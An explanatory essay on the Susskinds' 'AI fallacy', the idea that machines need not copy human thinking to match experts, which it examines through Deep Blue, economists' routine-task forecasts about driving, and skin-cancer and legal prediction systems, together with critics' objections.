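# The AI fallacy: Richard and Daniel Susskind on machines that need not think like people

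## What the AI fallacy is, and how a chess match suggested it

The AI fallacy is Richard and Daniel Susskind's name for the mistaken assumption that a machine can perform at expert level only by replicating the thinking of human experts. The term comes from their book *The Future of the Professions* (2015), which asks how technology will change the work of doctors, lawyers, teachers, accountants and other professionals. In their paper of the same title, Susskind and Susskind (2018) quote the definition from page 45 of the book, which calls the fallacy "the mistaken supposition" that the only way to produce a system as good as an expert or better is "to replicate the thinking processes of human specialists".

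Richard Susskind trained as a lawyer and wrote an Oxford doctorate on AI and law in the 1980s. His son Daniel is an economist. Richard had spent decades telling lawyers how technology would change their work, and, as Susskind and Susskind (2017) recount in *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions*, a doctor, teacher or architect would sometimes tell him after a talk that the same applied to them. The Susskinds' book grew out of those conversations. It starts from the fact that nobody can know everything, so people take their problems to professionals, who have what the Susskinds call practical expertise: the knowledge, experience, skill and know-how needed to solve those problems. On this view, clients want the expertise, and a human professional is one way to supply it. Many professionals reply that there can be no other way, because no machine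 could think as they do. The Susskinds call this reasoning the AI fallacy, and Richard had once made the mistake himself.

### A statute as a decision tree

In 1986 the United Kingdom passed the Latent Damage Act, which affects when it is too late to sue. Its wording is hard to follow, as in the provision that section 2 "shall not apply to an action to which this section applies". Phillip Capper, the leading expert on the Act, chaired the law school at Oxford and had written the main book on the subject. Between 1986 and 1988 Richard Susskind interviewed him about how he worked through problems and helped turn his explanations into the Latent Damage System, a program that non-experts could use. Susskind and Susskind describe it as the first commercially available AI system in law.

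The program was an expert system, the typical AI program of the 1980s, which applies rules drawn from what a human expert says about how they solve problems. Capper's rules took the form of a decision tree. The program asked the user a basic question, and the answer determined which question came next. At the end of the branch, the user learned whether the Act covered the case and when the right to sue ran out. In the 2017 lecture, Susskind and Susskind put the number of possible paths at over two million. Each path is a combination of answers rather than a separate piece of legal knowledge, so a run of only 21 yes-or-no questions gives 2²¹, or 2,097,152, paths.

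Richard, who built the Latent Damage System with Capper, says that it cut hours of research to minutes and that Capper still rates it above himself. Leith, who began a doctorate in the area around 1981 and soon turned sceptical, is more critical of legal expert systems in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). He names the Latent Damage System as one of those the public could obtain, but says that nobody used such systems, that their promoters oversold them, and that they generally amounted to little more than a list of boxes to tick. He thinks they failed because giving legal advice takes more than knowing the rules. Richard says they failed because they cost a lot to build, law firms that billed by the hour had no reason to finish in minutes, and the web then offered a cheaper way to publish legal guidance.

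The builders of expert systems could see at the time that their method only worked if experts could explain what they do. The Susskinds imagine asking a chess champion how he plays so well. He might offer a few tips, but he would end up appealing to intuition, gut reaction and experience. Doctors gave similar answers about diagnosis. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people use but struggle to put into words. Economists later used the same idea to forecast which jobs machines could take over. If an expert cannot state any rules, the builder of an expert system has nowhere to start, so Richard and his colleagues concluded in the 1980s that no computer would beat the world chess champion.

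The first half of that reasoning was sound, since an expert system cannot reproduce a skill that its owner cannot explain. The mistake was to conclude that no machine could reproduce it.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match.

A chess program of this kind has two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search follows the available moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on down a branching tree. The tree soon grows too large to follow to the end of the game, so the search stops at some depth and the evaluation function scores the positions reached. It bases each score on the pieces left on the board and on features such as the safety of the king. The program then works back up the tree, assuming that each side will choose what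 is best for itself.

Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between a position worth +5 to the program and one worth −3, while move B leaves a choice between +1 and 0. The opponent would choose the position worth −3 after A and the one worth 0 after B. The program therefore plays B, even though A could lead to the highest score. This procedure does not depend on a champion's account of how he recognises a good move, so it no longer mattered that Kasparov could not give one.

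Susskind and Susskind attribute the upset to processing power: Deep Blue could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player manages a hundred or so in a turn. Kasparov, in a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, gives 200 million. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* that 330 million positions a second was the highest speed it sustained during the match. It typically searched close to 200 million a second in quiet positions and about 100 million in sharp tactical ones. The match average, over searches longer than a minute, was 126 million, which is the best single figure for Deep Blue's speed when it beat Kasparov. The lower figure does not weaken the Susskinds' argument, since three minutes of search at that speed still covers some 23 billion positions.

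A more serious matter is how much chess knowledge people had put into the machine. An earlier version, which searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. For the rematch IBM more than doubled the number of chess chips, but Campbell and colleagues judged that the search was already good enough and spent "the vast majority" of their time between the matches on the evaluation function. It grew from around 6,400 features to over 8,000, many of them concepts that any serious player would recognise, such as passed pawns, trapped pieces and a rook on the seventh rank. Some of the new features dealt with weaknesses that had shown up in the 1996 games or in test games against Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster whom the team wanted as a consultant because he had beaten a smaller version of the machine 2–0. According to slides about the chip from Hot Chips, an engineering conference,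 one design aim was to include every evaluation term in the chess books.

Human play shaped the rest of the system too, even the search. The builders list a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for the win, and an "extended book" let the machine find reasonable opening moves where it had no prepared ones. Strong players follow some lines far deeper than a computer could if it searched every line equally, so the team made Deep Blue look further along forcing sequences, where one side has few sensible replies. This reduced its general search depth by about two half-moves.

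Richard told his 2017 audience that Kasparov had lost to brute processing power, lots of data and clever algorithms. He left out that Deep Blue also contained much of what grandmasters know, the part somebody had been able to put into words. But it did not copy how Kasparov thinks. Kasparov says human chess depends far more on judging a handful of moves correctly than on looking further ahead. Since the definition on page 45 concerns "thinking processes", Deep Blue is a fair counterexample to the assumption as the Susskinds worded it.

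A review of the book on the legal site Jotwell describes the fallacy more broadly, as the belief that a useful machine must either follow rules set by humans or mimic how humans solve problems. Deep Blue is a weaker counterexample to this version because its scoring followed thousands of criteria that people had set.

Patrick Winston, one of the earliest AI researchers, made the Susskinds' point when he wrote to them privately that "there are lots of ways of being smart that aren't smart like us". There was evidence for this in chess before the 1997 match. Kasparov dates the basic programming ideas to the 1960s and 1970s, and Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988, the year the Latent Damage System went on sale. An approach that didn't copy human thinking was therefore already available while people working on legal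 AI were ruling it out. The Susskinds say those people failed to foresee how fast computing power would grow.

### Purists, pragmatists and two ways of judging a machine

Daniel Susskind has since extended the contrast between the two systems to the history of the whole field. In *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*, Susskind (2026) calls AI researchers purists if they try to copy human anatomy, human reasoning or the rules people follow, and pragmatists if they use any method that performs the task. By this division, the Latent Damage System was purist work, and he treats Deep Blue's victory as the point when the pragmatists took over. Deep Blue's grandmaster knowledge fits the pragmatist label well enough, since pragmatists can borrow from people where it helps, but it fits less well with his description of a machine that played in a "fundamentally different way".

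In his 2025 book *How to Think About AI*, Richard Susskind divides the people who judge AI systems, rather than those who build them, into process-thinkers and outcome-thinkers. Process-thinkers judge a system by how it works, and outcome-thinkers by its results. *Why some people get AI wrong* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2025) gives his examples, the linguist Noam Chomsky, who dismisses AI, and the late statesman Henry Kissinger, who was deeply impressed by it. In an interview published as *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It* (Marr, 2025), Richard attributes the claim that machines cannot be creative or exercise judgement to process-thinking. He does not call machines creative either, because he regards creativity as a distinctively human process, but he says that they produce novel output and that this is a separate question.

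Process-thinking differs from the AI fallacy. Kasparov cared a great deal about how a machine plays chess, but he drew no false conclusion from that about how well it can play. He wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is, and he regretted that programmers had given up trying to build a program that would think about chess as a human does. In the same essay, he accepted that brute-force programs play the best chess.

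### The argument in steps

The reasoning that the Susskinds object to runs like this:

1. Experts perform this task by thinking in a way that no machine can reproduce.
2. A machine can match experts at a task only by reproducing their thinking.
3. Therefore no machine can match experts at this task.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is not a fallacy in the logic textbook's sense of an invalid step, but its second premise is false. If that premise were true, no machine could have beaten Kasparov without reproducing his thinking, but Deep Blue did. One such case is enough to refute the premise, because it is about every task. The first premise may still be true. Perhaps no machine thinks about chess as Kasparov does, but a machine can beat him without doing so.

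Without the second premise, the conclusion is unsupported, though it may still be true. Showing that a machine *will* match experts at some task requires a further premise, that another procedure for the task exists and that people can find and build it. In chess they could, partly because of the nature of the game. Both players can see the whole board at all times, and Kasparov thinks this makes chess directly susceptible to computing power. He contrasts it with poker, where players hide their cards and bluff, though he noted in 2010 that computers were getting better at poker too.

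Although the match disproved a general claim about machines, Deep Blue's chips could not have been used for other jobs, such as work on contracts or X-rays. The part of each chip that generated moves was an eight-by-eight array of circuits, which its builders call "effectively a silicon chessboard".

A sceptic can also fall back on a narrower premise, that *this particular* task can only be done by thinking as people do. Deep Blue has no bearing on that premise. But the sceptic then needs a reason specific to the task. "Machines do not think like us" is not enough, because that was equally true when Deep Blue won at chess.

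Daniel Susskind draws two further conclusions in *Preparing for a world without work*, an extract from his book *A World Without Work* (2020). The first, which follows from the argument, is that if machines need not copy human intelligence, the gaps in what science knows about the brain matter much less than people suppose. The second is less secure. He pictures a vast warehouse of possible designs for capable machines, of which natural selection has searched one small corner, and finds it hard to see how people will not come across designs that surpass any human being. The number of possible designs is a reason to think that better ones exist, but it is no guide to how long the search will take or which tasks people will find a design for first.

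## Driving a car: what economists said machines could not do

By the early 2000s economists had plenty of evidence that firms which adopted computers also employed more graduates, but no good explanation for it. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) looked for one by breaking jobs down into tasks and asking which tasks a computer could perform. Their answer, which economists call the ALM hypothesis after the authors' initials, shaped forecasts about automation for more than a decade.

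The reasoning goes like this:

1. A computer follows explicit rules that a programmer has written.
2. Programmers can therefore automate a task if they can write down rules for it. Autor and colleagues call such tasks routine. Their examples include monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line.
3. People perform many other tasks with tacit knowledge, so nobody can write down the rules. These tasks are non-routine.
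4. Computers therefore replace people in routine tasks but not in non-routine ones.
5. As routine work gets cheaper, people who do non-routine work become more productive. A lawyer who can search the literature quickly, for instance, does better research.

Driving was a natural example of a non-routine task because Polanyi himself had said that studying the theory of the motor car does not teach anyone to drive. Autor and colleagues wrote that driving through city traffic needs visual and motor skills that "cannot at present be described in terms of a set of programmable rules".

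They also put the hypothesis into an equation. Write R for routine labour, N for non-routine labour, C for computers and Q for output:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where β lies between 0 and 1

The formula adds computers (C) to routine labour (R), so a firm can swap one for the other, but nothing can replace non-routine labour (N). Suppose β is ½, and R + C and N both equal 100. Output is then 100. If computers become so cheap that R + C rises to 400, output doubles to 200, and so does the value of an extra unit of non-routine labour. But if N falls to zero, output is zero, however many computers the firm buys.

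The hypothesis fitted the data available at the time. In the United States, routine work declined from the 1970s and non-routine analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. Autor and colleagues calculated that their model could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

### Three forecasts

This tradition was less successful at predicting what machines would do next. *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (Susskind, 2017) lists three tasks that economists in the tradition thought machines could not readily do. In 2003 they named driving, and a type of driverless car appeared two years later. In 2013 they named taking orders and waiting at tables. Later that year the restaurant chains Chili's and Applebee's announced that they were installing 100,000 tablets on which customers could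 order and pay. In 2015 they named identifying a bird's species from a fleeting glimpse, and an app could do this before the end of the year.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. Susskind adds in a note that the first driverless cars were at a low level on the five-level scale engineers use for vehicle autonomy, and he credits this point to Frank Levy, who co-wrote the 2003 paper. The restaurant tablets are a weak example because recording an order is a routine task by any definition, and the tablets don't do a waiter's physical work, such as carrying plates. Daniel Susskind said in 2026 that the bird app can identify a bird from a photo, but a still image provides more information than a birdwatcher gets from a fleeting glimpse.

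Driving is the strongest case, because driverless cars now carry passengers through city traffic, the task the 2003 paper named. Machines can also read scrawled handwriting on cheques, the paper's other everyday example.

### Two explanations

Economists noticed that machines were doing tasks thought to be beyond them. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, explained this by saying that machines can learn from human examples and so infer the rules that people "tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand". On this account the ALM hypothesis still holds, because the tasks were more routine than anyone realised and the new technology reveals their hidden rules.

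Susskind argues that the machines follow different rules from people. He accepts that some may have picked up people's tacit rules, but thinks this explains only part of what has happened.

The disagreement is easier to see with three sets of rules, each containing the one before:

- the rules that people can state;
- the rules that people follow, whether or not they can state them;
- the rules that a machine could follow to get the task done.

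Under the ALM hypothesis, programmers can use only the first set. Under Autor's explanation, they can also use the second, and under Susskind's, all three.

In 2004, Levy and Murnane gave the example of a bakery truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic, and found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would replicate the driver's behaviour. Some of the rules are easy to state, such as signalling and giving way. But a driver also judges whether a gap is big enough, perhaps from the way an approaching car seems to be slowing down, and could not say exactly how. The rules behind that judgement belong in the second set. A machine could instead measure that the approaching car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second, calculate that it will arrive in four seconds, and wait because the turn takes five. Real driverless cars do something far more complicated,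 but even this crude rule belongs only in the third set, because people do not make this calculation when they turn left.

Autor's description of the Google car, which Susskind quotes, fits the third set better than the second. The car compared its sensor readings with maps people had painstakingly prepared to show the exact position of every road, signal and sign. Autor thought it was less like a human driver than like "a train running on invisible tracks".

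The maps are also a partial defence of the ALM hypothesis. Autor and colleagues had noted in 2003 that engineers can often automate a manual task that seems to need human flexibility by controlling the environment. Mapping every street in advance is one way to do this. To this extent the Google car succeeded because people had made the task easier, and neither explanation takes much account of this.

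In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the economist Michael Piore raises a more basic doubt about whether tacit knowledge can be codified at all. He has watched factory workers take over new equipment from the engineers who designed it, come to understand it differently, and struggle to explain what they know. If his doubt is justified, some of the rules people follow may lie outside the third set, in which case the sets do not nest. This is a problem for Autor's explanation, which depends on machines recovering those rules, but not for Susskind's argument, which only requires a machine to have some procedure that works. Piore also objects to splitting work into separate tasks, because much of what workers know depends on how the tasks fit together. This objection applies equally to Susskind and Autor.

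Nobody can easily read off the rules that a learning system has arrived at, so it is hard to settle which explanation is right for a particular machine. Susskind credits Autor with this point and argues that it favours the broader explanation, because if nobody can check that a machine's rules resemble a person's, economists should allow for the possibility that they don't. That seems right, though it doesn't show that the rules are different.

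### From "routine" to "routinisable"

Susskind proposes replacing "routine" with "routinisable". A task is routinisable if someone can compose a procedure that lets a machine perform it, whether or not people do it that way. His new hypothesis is that machines replace people in routinisable tasks and complement them in the rest, and that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time.

The ALM hypothesis is a special case of this one. If machines could only use rules that people can state, the third set would shrink to the first, and a task would be routinisable exactly when it was routine. People building expert systems in the 1980s were roughly in this situation. Once machines can use other rules, the fact that a task is routine is only one sign that a machine might be able to do it.

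People's inability to explain how they do a task may not be a reliable sign that machines can't do it. Susskind cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate, then or later, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. People recognise a bird at a glance, too quickly to explain how. The ALM hypothesis therefore treated this task as safe from automation, but it is at risk by Ng's rule of thumb.

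### Did the economists commit the AI fallacy?

In his 2026 lecture, Daniel Susskind called the economists old-fashioned purists, like the builders of expert systems. The 2003 paper only partly supports this description.

In one of its footnotes, Autor and colleagues even call a similar idea a fallacy. They write that a computer need not reproduce "all of the functions of a human" to take over a task that workers used to do. Susskind reads this as a sign that economists knew machines could work differently from people. But the footnote's example is the cash machine, which has replaced many of a bank teller's functions although it cannot verify signatures or make polite conversation. The machine leaves those things out rather than doing them in a different way. The footnote is about how much of a worker's job a machine has to do, so someone could agree with it and still believe that the machine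 has to think as the worker does, which is the AI fallacy.

The paper's definition of a routine task is not an example of the AI fallacy either. It says that machines can accomplish such a task by following explicit programmed rules, but not where the rules must come from, so read literally it would cover Deep Blue's search. The problem arises when the authors bring in Polanyi and treat what people cannot put into words as a guide to which tasks have no programmable rules. In a 2014 passage that Susskind quotes, Autor stated the stronger assumption that a programmer must first fully understand the steps of a task and then make the machine "precisely simulate these steps". That is very close to the AI fallacy, but Autor didn't think this was the only approach, since his 2014 paper also describes machine learning as an alternative.

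The 2003 paper also limited its claims to the present. It said that driving was beyond programmers "at present" and that creative and problem-solving tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers. Another footnote mentions neural networks, which learn to recognise patterns, as a technology under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Daniel Susskind acknowledges that the early literature hedged in this way. His father, Richard, was less careful in 2017, when he told an audience that leading labour economists had called driverless cars unimaginable and said they would never happen. In the closest passage Daniel quotes, the remark about the bakery truck, Levy and Murnane said only that it was hard to imagine discovering the rules.

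Susskind has a better complaint about how economists later used the hypothesis. He distinguishes a weak version, that machines are better at routine tasks than at non-routine ones, from a strong version, that they cannot do non-routine tasks at all. Autor and colleagues say that their model needs only the weak version, but their equation uses the strong one, as do most later models that rely on the hypothesis. Because nothing can ever replace N in the equation, it treats a present limit on machines as permanent. In his doctoral thesis, *Technology and Employment*, Susskind (2016) argues that economists' optimism about work in the 21st century depends on this assumption. If he is right, they based that optimism on what computers could not do in 2003.

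Autor has since changed his mind about much of this. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022), he says that AI "overturns" the assumption that computers can only do tasks whose rules people understand. For example, it is very hard to write a definition of a chair that includes stools and rocking chairs but excludes tables, yet a machine can learn from labelled pictures to recognise chairs. He still describes this as acquiring tacit knowledge, as he did in 2014. But he adds that the machine's internal representation has "essentially no relationship" to the problem as a human would understand it, which is effectively Susskind's explanation.

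### What "routinisable" can forecast

Autor still finds it useful to divide work into tasks, but he admits that without the old rule the approach makes fewer crisp predictions. Susskind's replacement has the same problem. If we can only find out that a task is routinisable by waiting until a machine does it, his hypothesis amounts to saying that machines will do the tasks that machines can do. The thesis goes further with the claim that "in the limit everything is routinisable at a cost". If so, calling a task routinisable rules nothing out, whereas people could discover that the ALM hypothesis was wrong because it did rule things out.

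In a January 2020 talk at the Oxford Martin School, Susskind mentioned three features that make a task easier to automate: a clear goal, an easy way to tell whether the machine has achieved it, and plenty of data to learn from. Identifying cats in photographs has all three. But he thinks any list of what machines can and cannot do will soon be out of date, and compares people who make such lists to the painters of the Forth Bridge, who supposedly had to start again as soon as they finished.

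He advises people to stop trying to define what machines cannot do and to assume that machines will gradually take on more of the tasks people perform, which he calls task encroachment. He is confident that this will continue, barring catastrophe.

Task encroachment is a more sensible default than assuming that today's limits are permanent. An economist who had assumed it in 2003 would not have treated driving as a safe occupation for the century. But it predicts only that machines will take on more tasks, not which ones they will take on first or when, and someone deciding whether to train as a driver or a nurse needs to know which job machines will take on first. Serôdio, in *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, argues that the order in which AI masters tasks may matter more to the economy than how capable it is at its best. Economists who want to know that order now tend to ask experts or members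 of the public which tasks AI can currently do, taking each task in turn. Autor thinks this makes sense because nobody has a good general account of what AI can do.

Even when a machine can do a task, it may cost too much to be worth buying. Susskind gives the example of robots that fold laundry more productively than people do but cost so much that it makes more sense to pay a cleaner. Forecasting jobs therefore requires predicting both what machines will be able to do and whether anyone will use them to do it.

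### Driverless cars in 2026

The Susskinds' own record on driving shows how hard it is to predict machines' progress. In their 2017 lecture, Richard said that most advanced economies expected driverless vehicles to dominate car and truck driving by the mid-2020s. He was reporting other people's expectations, but he offered them as evidence that "we are moving at a remarkable rate".

Machines do not dominate driving. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's driverless car project, was providing more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. The service is large, but it only offers taxi rides. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, all in or around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

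The cars themselves drive well. Waymo calculates that over those miles they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the vehicles and software keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by older versions. An outside comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered four cities and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers.

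None of this settles the argument between Autor and Susskind about whose rules the cars follow, because a machine that had learned to drive exactly as people do, but never got tired, would also crash less. Human drivers, as the institute's president pointed out, can be drunk, drowsy or distracted.

Despite this record, Waymo has lost access to some roads. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but on 11 November the state barred its driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides across the country. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, and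 had begun restoring the rides in late July.

Better average safety may not be enough for Waymo to return to those roads. California wants the company to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Reimer thinks the public will expect robotaxis to be "magnitudes safer" than people before they can spread much further. He also objects to calling the cars autonomous, since remote staff can step in when one runs into trouble. The service therefore still relies on some human labour, even though nobody sits in the driver's seat.

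The old claim that machines cannot drive is still wrong despite the missed date, but the incidents suggest that the weak version of the ALM hypothesis is still partly right. Freeways are in many ways simpler than city streets, yet the cars had trouble there with a closure and a police manoeuvre, the parts of driving that are hardest to write rules for in advance.

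## Diagnosis and legal advice: can a machine do without judgement?

Professionals who doubt that a machine could do their work often say that the work takes judgement. When asked what judgement is, they tend to cite intuition and experience, as the Susskinds' imagined chess champion did. The Susskinds think we should ask what problem judgement solves, rather than "How could a machine ever exercise judgment?" Their answer is uncertainty. A patient who doesn't know whether a mole is dangerous, or a client who can't tell whether she has a case, goes to someone who has seen many similar ones. The Susskinds think a machine can often handle this uncertainty better than a person, and obviously so, because it can draw on far more past cases than anyone could see in a lifetime.

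This reply avoids the AI fallacy, since a machine might reduce a patient's uncertainty without having anything like a doctor's intuition. But it works only if uncertainty is the whole problem. The Susskinds imagine the client asking "in your judgment, what should I do?" The client is asking both how likely the various possibilities are and what to do about them, and a person who knows all the odds may still not know what to do.

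### A network that classifies moles

The Susskinds' main medical example is a system from Stanford University. *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers built it from 129,450 clinical images covering 2,032 diseases. They started with a neural network already trained to sort 1.28 million everyday photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They then trained it on the skin images, each labelled with a disease, by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to reduce its errors. Given a new photograph, the network calculates a probability for each of 757 classes of disease. The probability of melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, is the sum of the probabilities for all the melanoma classes.

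The researchers compared the network with dermatologists on three sets of images for which biopsies had established the diagnosis. The first set contained 135 photographs of common skin cancers and harmless growths, the second 130 photographs of melanomas and harmless moles, and the third 111 images of melanomas and moles taken through a dermoscope, an instrument for examining skin. Between 21 and 25 dermatologists took each test, and for each image said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient.

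Performance on such a test is measured by sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, and specificity, the share of harmless lesions cleared. Each dermatologist had one pair of figures, but the network had a curve of them, because it produces a probability and the researchers could vary how high that had to be before a lesion counted as suspicious. Most of the dermatologists fell below the curve, so the network could have caught more cancers than they did while clearing as many harmless lesions. On each test, the network had a more than 91% chance of giving a randomly chosen cancer a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless lesion.

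Nobody had to write down how a dermatologist recognises a melanoma, so this is good evidence for the Susskinds. Dermatologists still contributed a great deal by labelling the images and drawing up the classification of diseases, but they supplied their answers rather than their reasoning. The test was narrower than a consultation. Esteva and colleagues acknowledge that a dermatologist's diagnosis draws on more than the look of a single lesion, and call for tests in real clinics.

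The Susskinds describe the system inaccurately when they say that it runs an algorithm through the 129,450 past cases, "hunting for similarities" with the new photograph. The old cases affected the network's weights during training, and it applies those weights to the new photograph without looking anything up. The Susskinds are partly right about similarity, because the researchers found that lesions of the same type clustered together in the network's internal representation. But if a program stored the old photographs and retrieved the closest matches, a doctor could check whether they matched for a sensible reason. The network provides no matches to check, and it may have learned to group images by something unrelated to disease.

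### Rulers and ink

Networks trained on one collection of skin images learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. By a rough count in *Interpretations are useful* (2019), 13% of the collection's cancerous images contained some sort of measure, against 5% of the benign ones. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that rulers are linked to cancer because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them. A network that relies on the ruler therefore relies on some of the clinical judgement it was supposed to do without. The cue is useless in a clinic that puts a ruler beside every mole it photographs.

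Ink on the skin can cause more errors. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019), one network correctly cleared 84.1% of harmless lesions in unmarked images but only 45.8% in marked ones. The share of cancers it detected rose from 95.7% to 100%, so counting only missed cancers would have made the ink seem helpful.

People can correct such faults once they know about them. Cropping out the ink significantly improved the network's specificity. The introduction to the *Special Issue on “Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis Using Machine Learning Approaches”* describes another case, in which Nauta and colleagues found a model relying on colour calibration charts that appeared in some of the photographs. They largely removed the problem by editing charts into all of them. Such cues are hard to notice because a test on images from the same source will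 contain them too. *CAMEO* notes that these shortcuts show up only as gaps in performance between skin tones, devices and clinics. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a more direct check, in which researchers used generative AI to alter images until a classifier rated them more benign or more malignant. Two dermatologists then examined the altered images to work out which features had made the difference.

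None of this supports the AI fallacy. A network can examine a mole differently from a dermatologist, as long as it relies on features that go with cancer in new clinics as well as those where it was tested. But results alone are not enough to judge a system, because they come only from the places where somebody has tested it, and how it reaches its answers is evidence about whether they will hold elsewhere.

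The accuracy of software already on the market varies widely from place to place. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested one commercial classifier at two clinics in Queensland, Australia, on 373 lesions that experienced doctors suspected of being melanoma. The software flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas confirmed by biopsy and cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions, an accuracy of 56.6%. In studies in the United States and Europe, the same device was between 81% and 88% accurate.

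It isn't clear that incidental cues contributed to this. The doctors had already picked out the lesions as suspicious, so there were few easy cases, and none of the invasive melanomas was more than a millimetre thick. Miller and colleagues expect the software to do better on thicker ones, and they warn that the studies are hard to compare directly. Still, a Queensland doctor who bought the device because of the European figures would have been badly misled.

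### The odds and the decision

Someone who called all 373 lesions harmless would have been right 69% of the time, more often than the software, but would have missed every melanoma. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy lower it equally.

A doctor has to decide how much worse the missed cancer is. In a simplified version of the choice, suppose that it is k times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and that p is the probability of melanoma. The biopsy is then the better option when p × k is greater than 1 − p, or in other words when

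p > 1 / (1 + k)

If k is 19, the doctor should biopsy any lesion with more than a 5% chance of being melanoma. If k is 99, the threshold falls to 1%. A machine that handles uncertainty well will give a good estimate of p. But nobody can learn k from photographs of moles, because it depends on how the patient feels about scars, worry and the risk of dying. A machine could ask the patient about these things, and a busy doctor may not. Somebody still has to settle k, and the manufacturer of the Queensland software had already fixed the score at which a lesion counted as suspicious.

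The same gap exists in law. In their 2017 lecture, Susskind and Susskind describe Lex Machina, a system that started at Stanford and predicts the outcome of patent disputes, reportedly more accurately than many lawyers. It holds records of more than 100,000 cases, with details such as the judge, the court, the law firms and the size of the claim, but no patent law. Richard says that when a chief executive asks "What are our chances of winning?", lawyers treat a statistical question as a legal one.

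He is right about that question, but clients seldom have only that question. Suppose a claimant has a 60% chance of winning £1 million and will spend £200,000 on the case, win or lose. Going to court is worth £400,000 on average, which is more than a settlement offer of £350,000. Given the same forecast, a large company might reasonably refuse the offer, while someone who would lose their home if the case failed might reasonably accept it.

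The Susskinds' other legal example is a system built by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman to predict US Supreme Court decisions. It uses 200 years of case data, with up to 240 variables for each case, and the Susskinds say it does as well as leading legal scholars. That is impressive only if the scholars do clearly better than someone with no expertise could. If a court overturned 65% of the rulings it reviewed, for example, a person who guessed "overturned" every time would be right 65% of the time.

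Even a perfect system of this kind could not replace the court, because it forecasts what judges will do, and a judge deciding how to rule is not looking for a forecast of her own behaviour. It could much more easily replace lawyers' advice on the likely outcome than judges' decisions.

### What Pasquale and Gardner object to

In *Automating the Professions*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale criticises the Susskinds for treating professionals as people who deliver expertise. He argues that no machine can simply take over a professional's work, because much of it is often deciding what the task is. One of his examples, from American health insurance, is whether 25 miles, or 50, is too far to ask a policyholder to travel to see a gastroenterologist. Data on roads and car ownership would help, but someone still has to decide what distance is reasonable.

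Pasquale also says that professional work has no single measure of success. A lawyer has to fight for the client but also has duties to the court. A doctor may have to choose between prolonging a patient's life and protecting the quality of the time left, and a teacher between helping disruptive pupils and sending them out so the others can learn. These choices are harder than setting k for a mole, because people may not agree that the two sides can be measured on one scale. Pasquale thinks this is why society insists that a human be directly responsible for them.

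He adds that people are owed reasons. Nobody should lose benefits or go to prison "simply because a computer said yes or no". Companies often keep their data and code secret, so the people affected can't challenge the result. Secrecy and opacity are different problems, though. A legislature could order a company to publish its code, but if the system is a neural network, publishing the code might not give anyone an explanation they could follow.

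Pasquale also objects to the Susskinds' use of evidence. They cite Frey and Osborne, who estimated how likely computers were to take over various occupations, for the claim that only 1% of tax preparation work is safe. According to Pasquale, the Susskinds ignore the same study's low estimates for surgeons, teachers and clergy, and its figure of under 4% for lawyers. He says they also give no credible estimate of how much legal work machines could do. Dana Remus and Frank Levy, one of the economists behind the ALM hypothesis, attempted such an estimate and project far milder effects on the profession.

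The charge of selective quotation is fair, but the forecasts are weak support for either side, given how economists' predictions about driving turned out. Pasquale has better evidence from the economist James Bessen, who found that the number of paralegals grew robustly even as software for searching legal documents became a billion-dollar business doing work that paralegals used to do. But this is evidence about jobs, and it doesn't show that the software was bad at the task. If anything, it suggests the software was good at it.

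In one place Pasquale comes close to the AI fallacy himself. He writes that software has trouble "mimicking" the creativity and perceptiveness of good nurses and surgeons, which is an obstacle only if software has to mimic them to do the work. His main objections don't depend on this claim, and would stand even if machines made every diagnosis better than doctors do.

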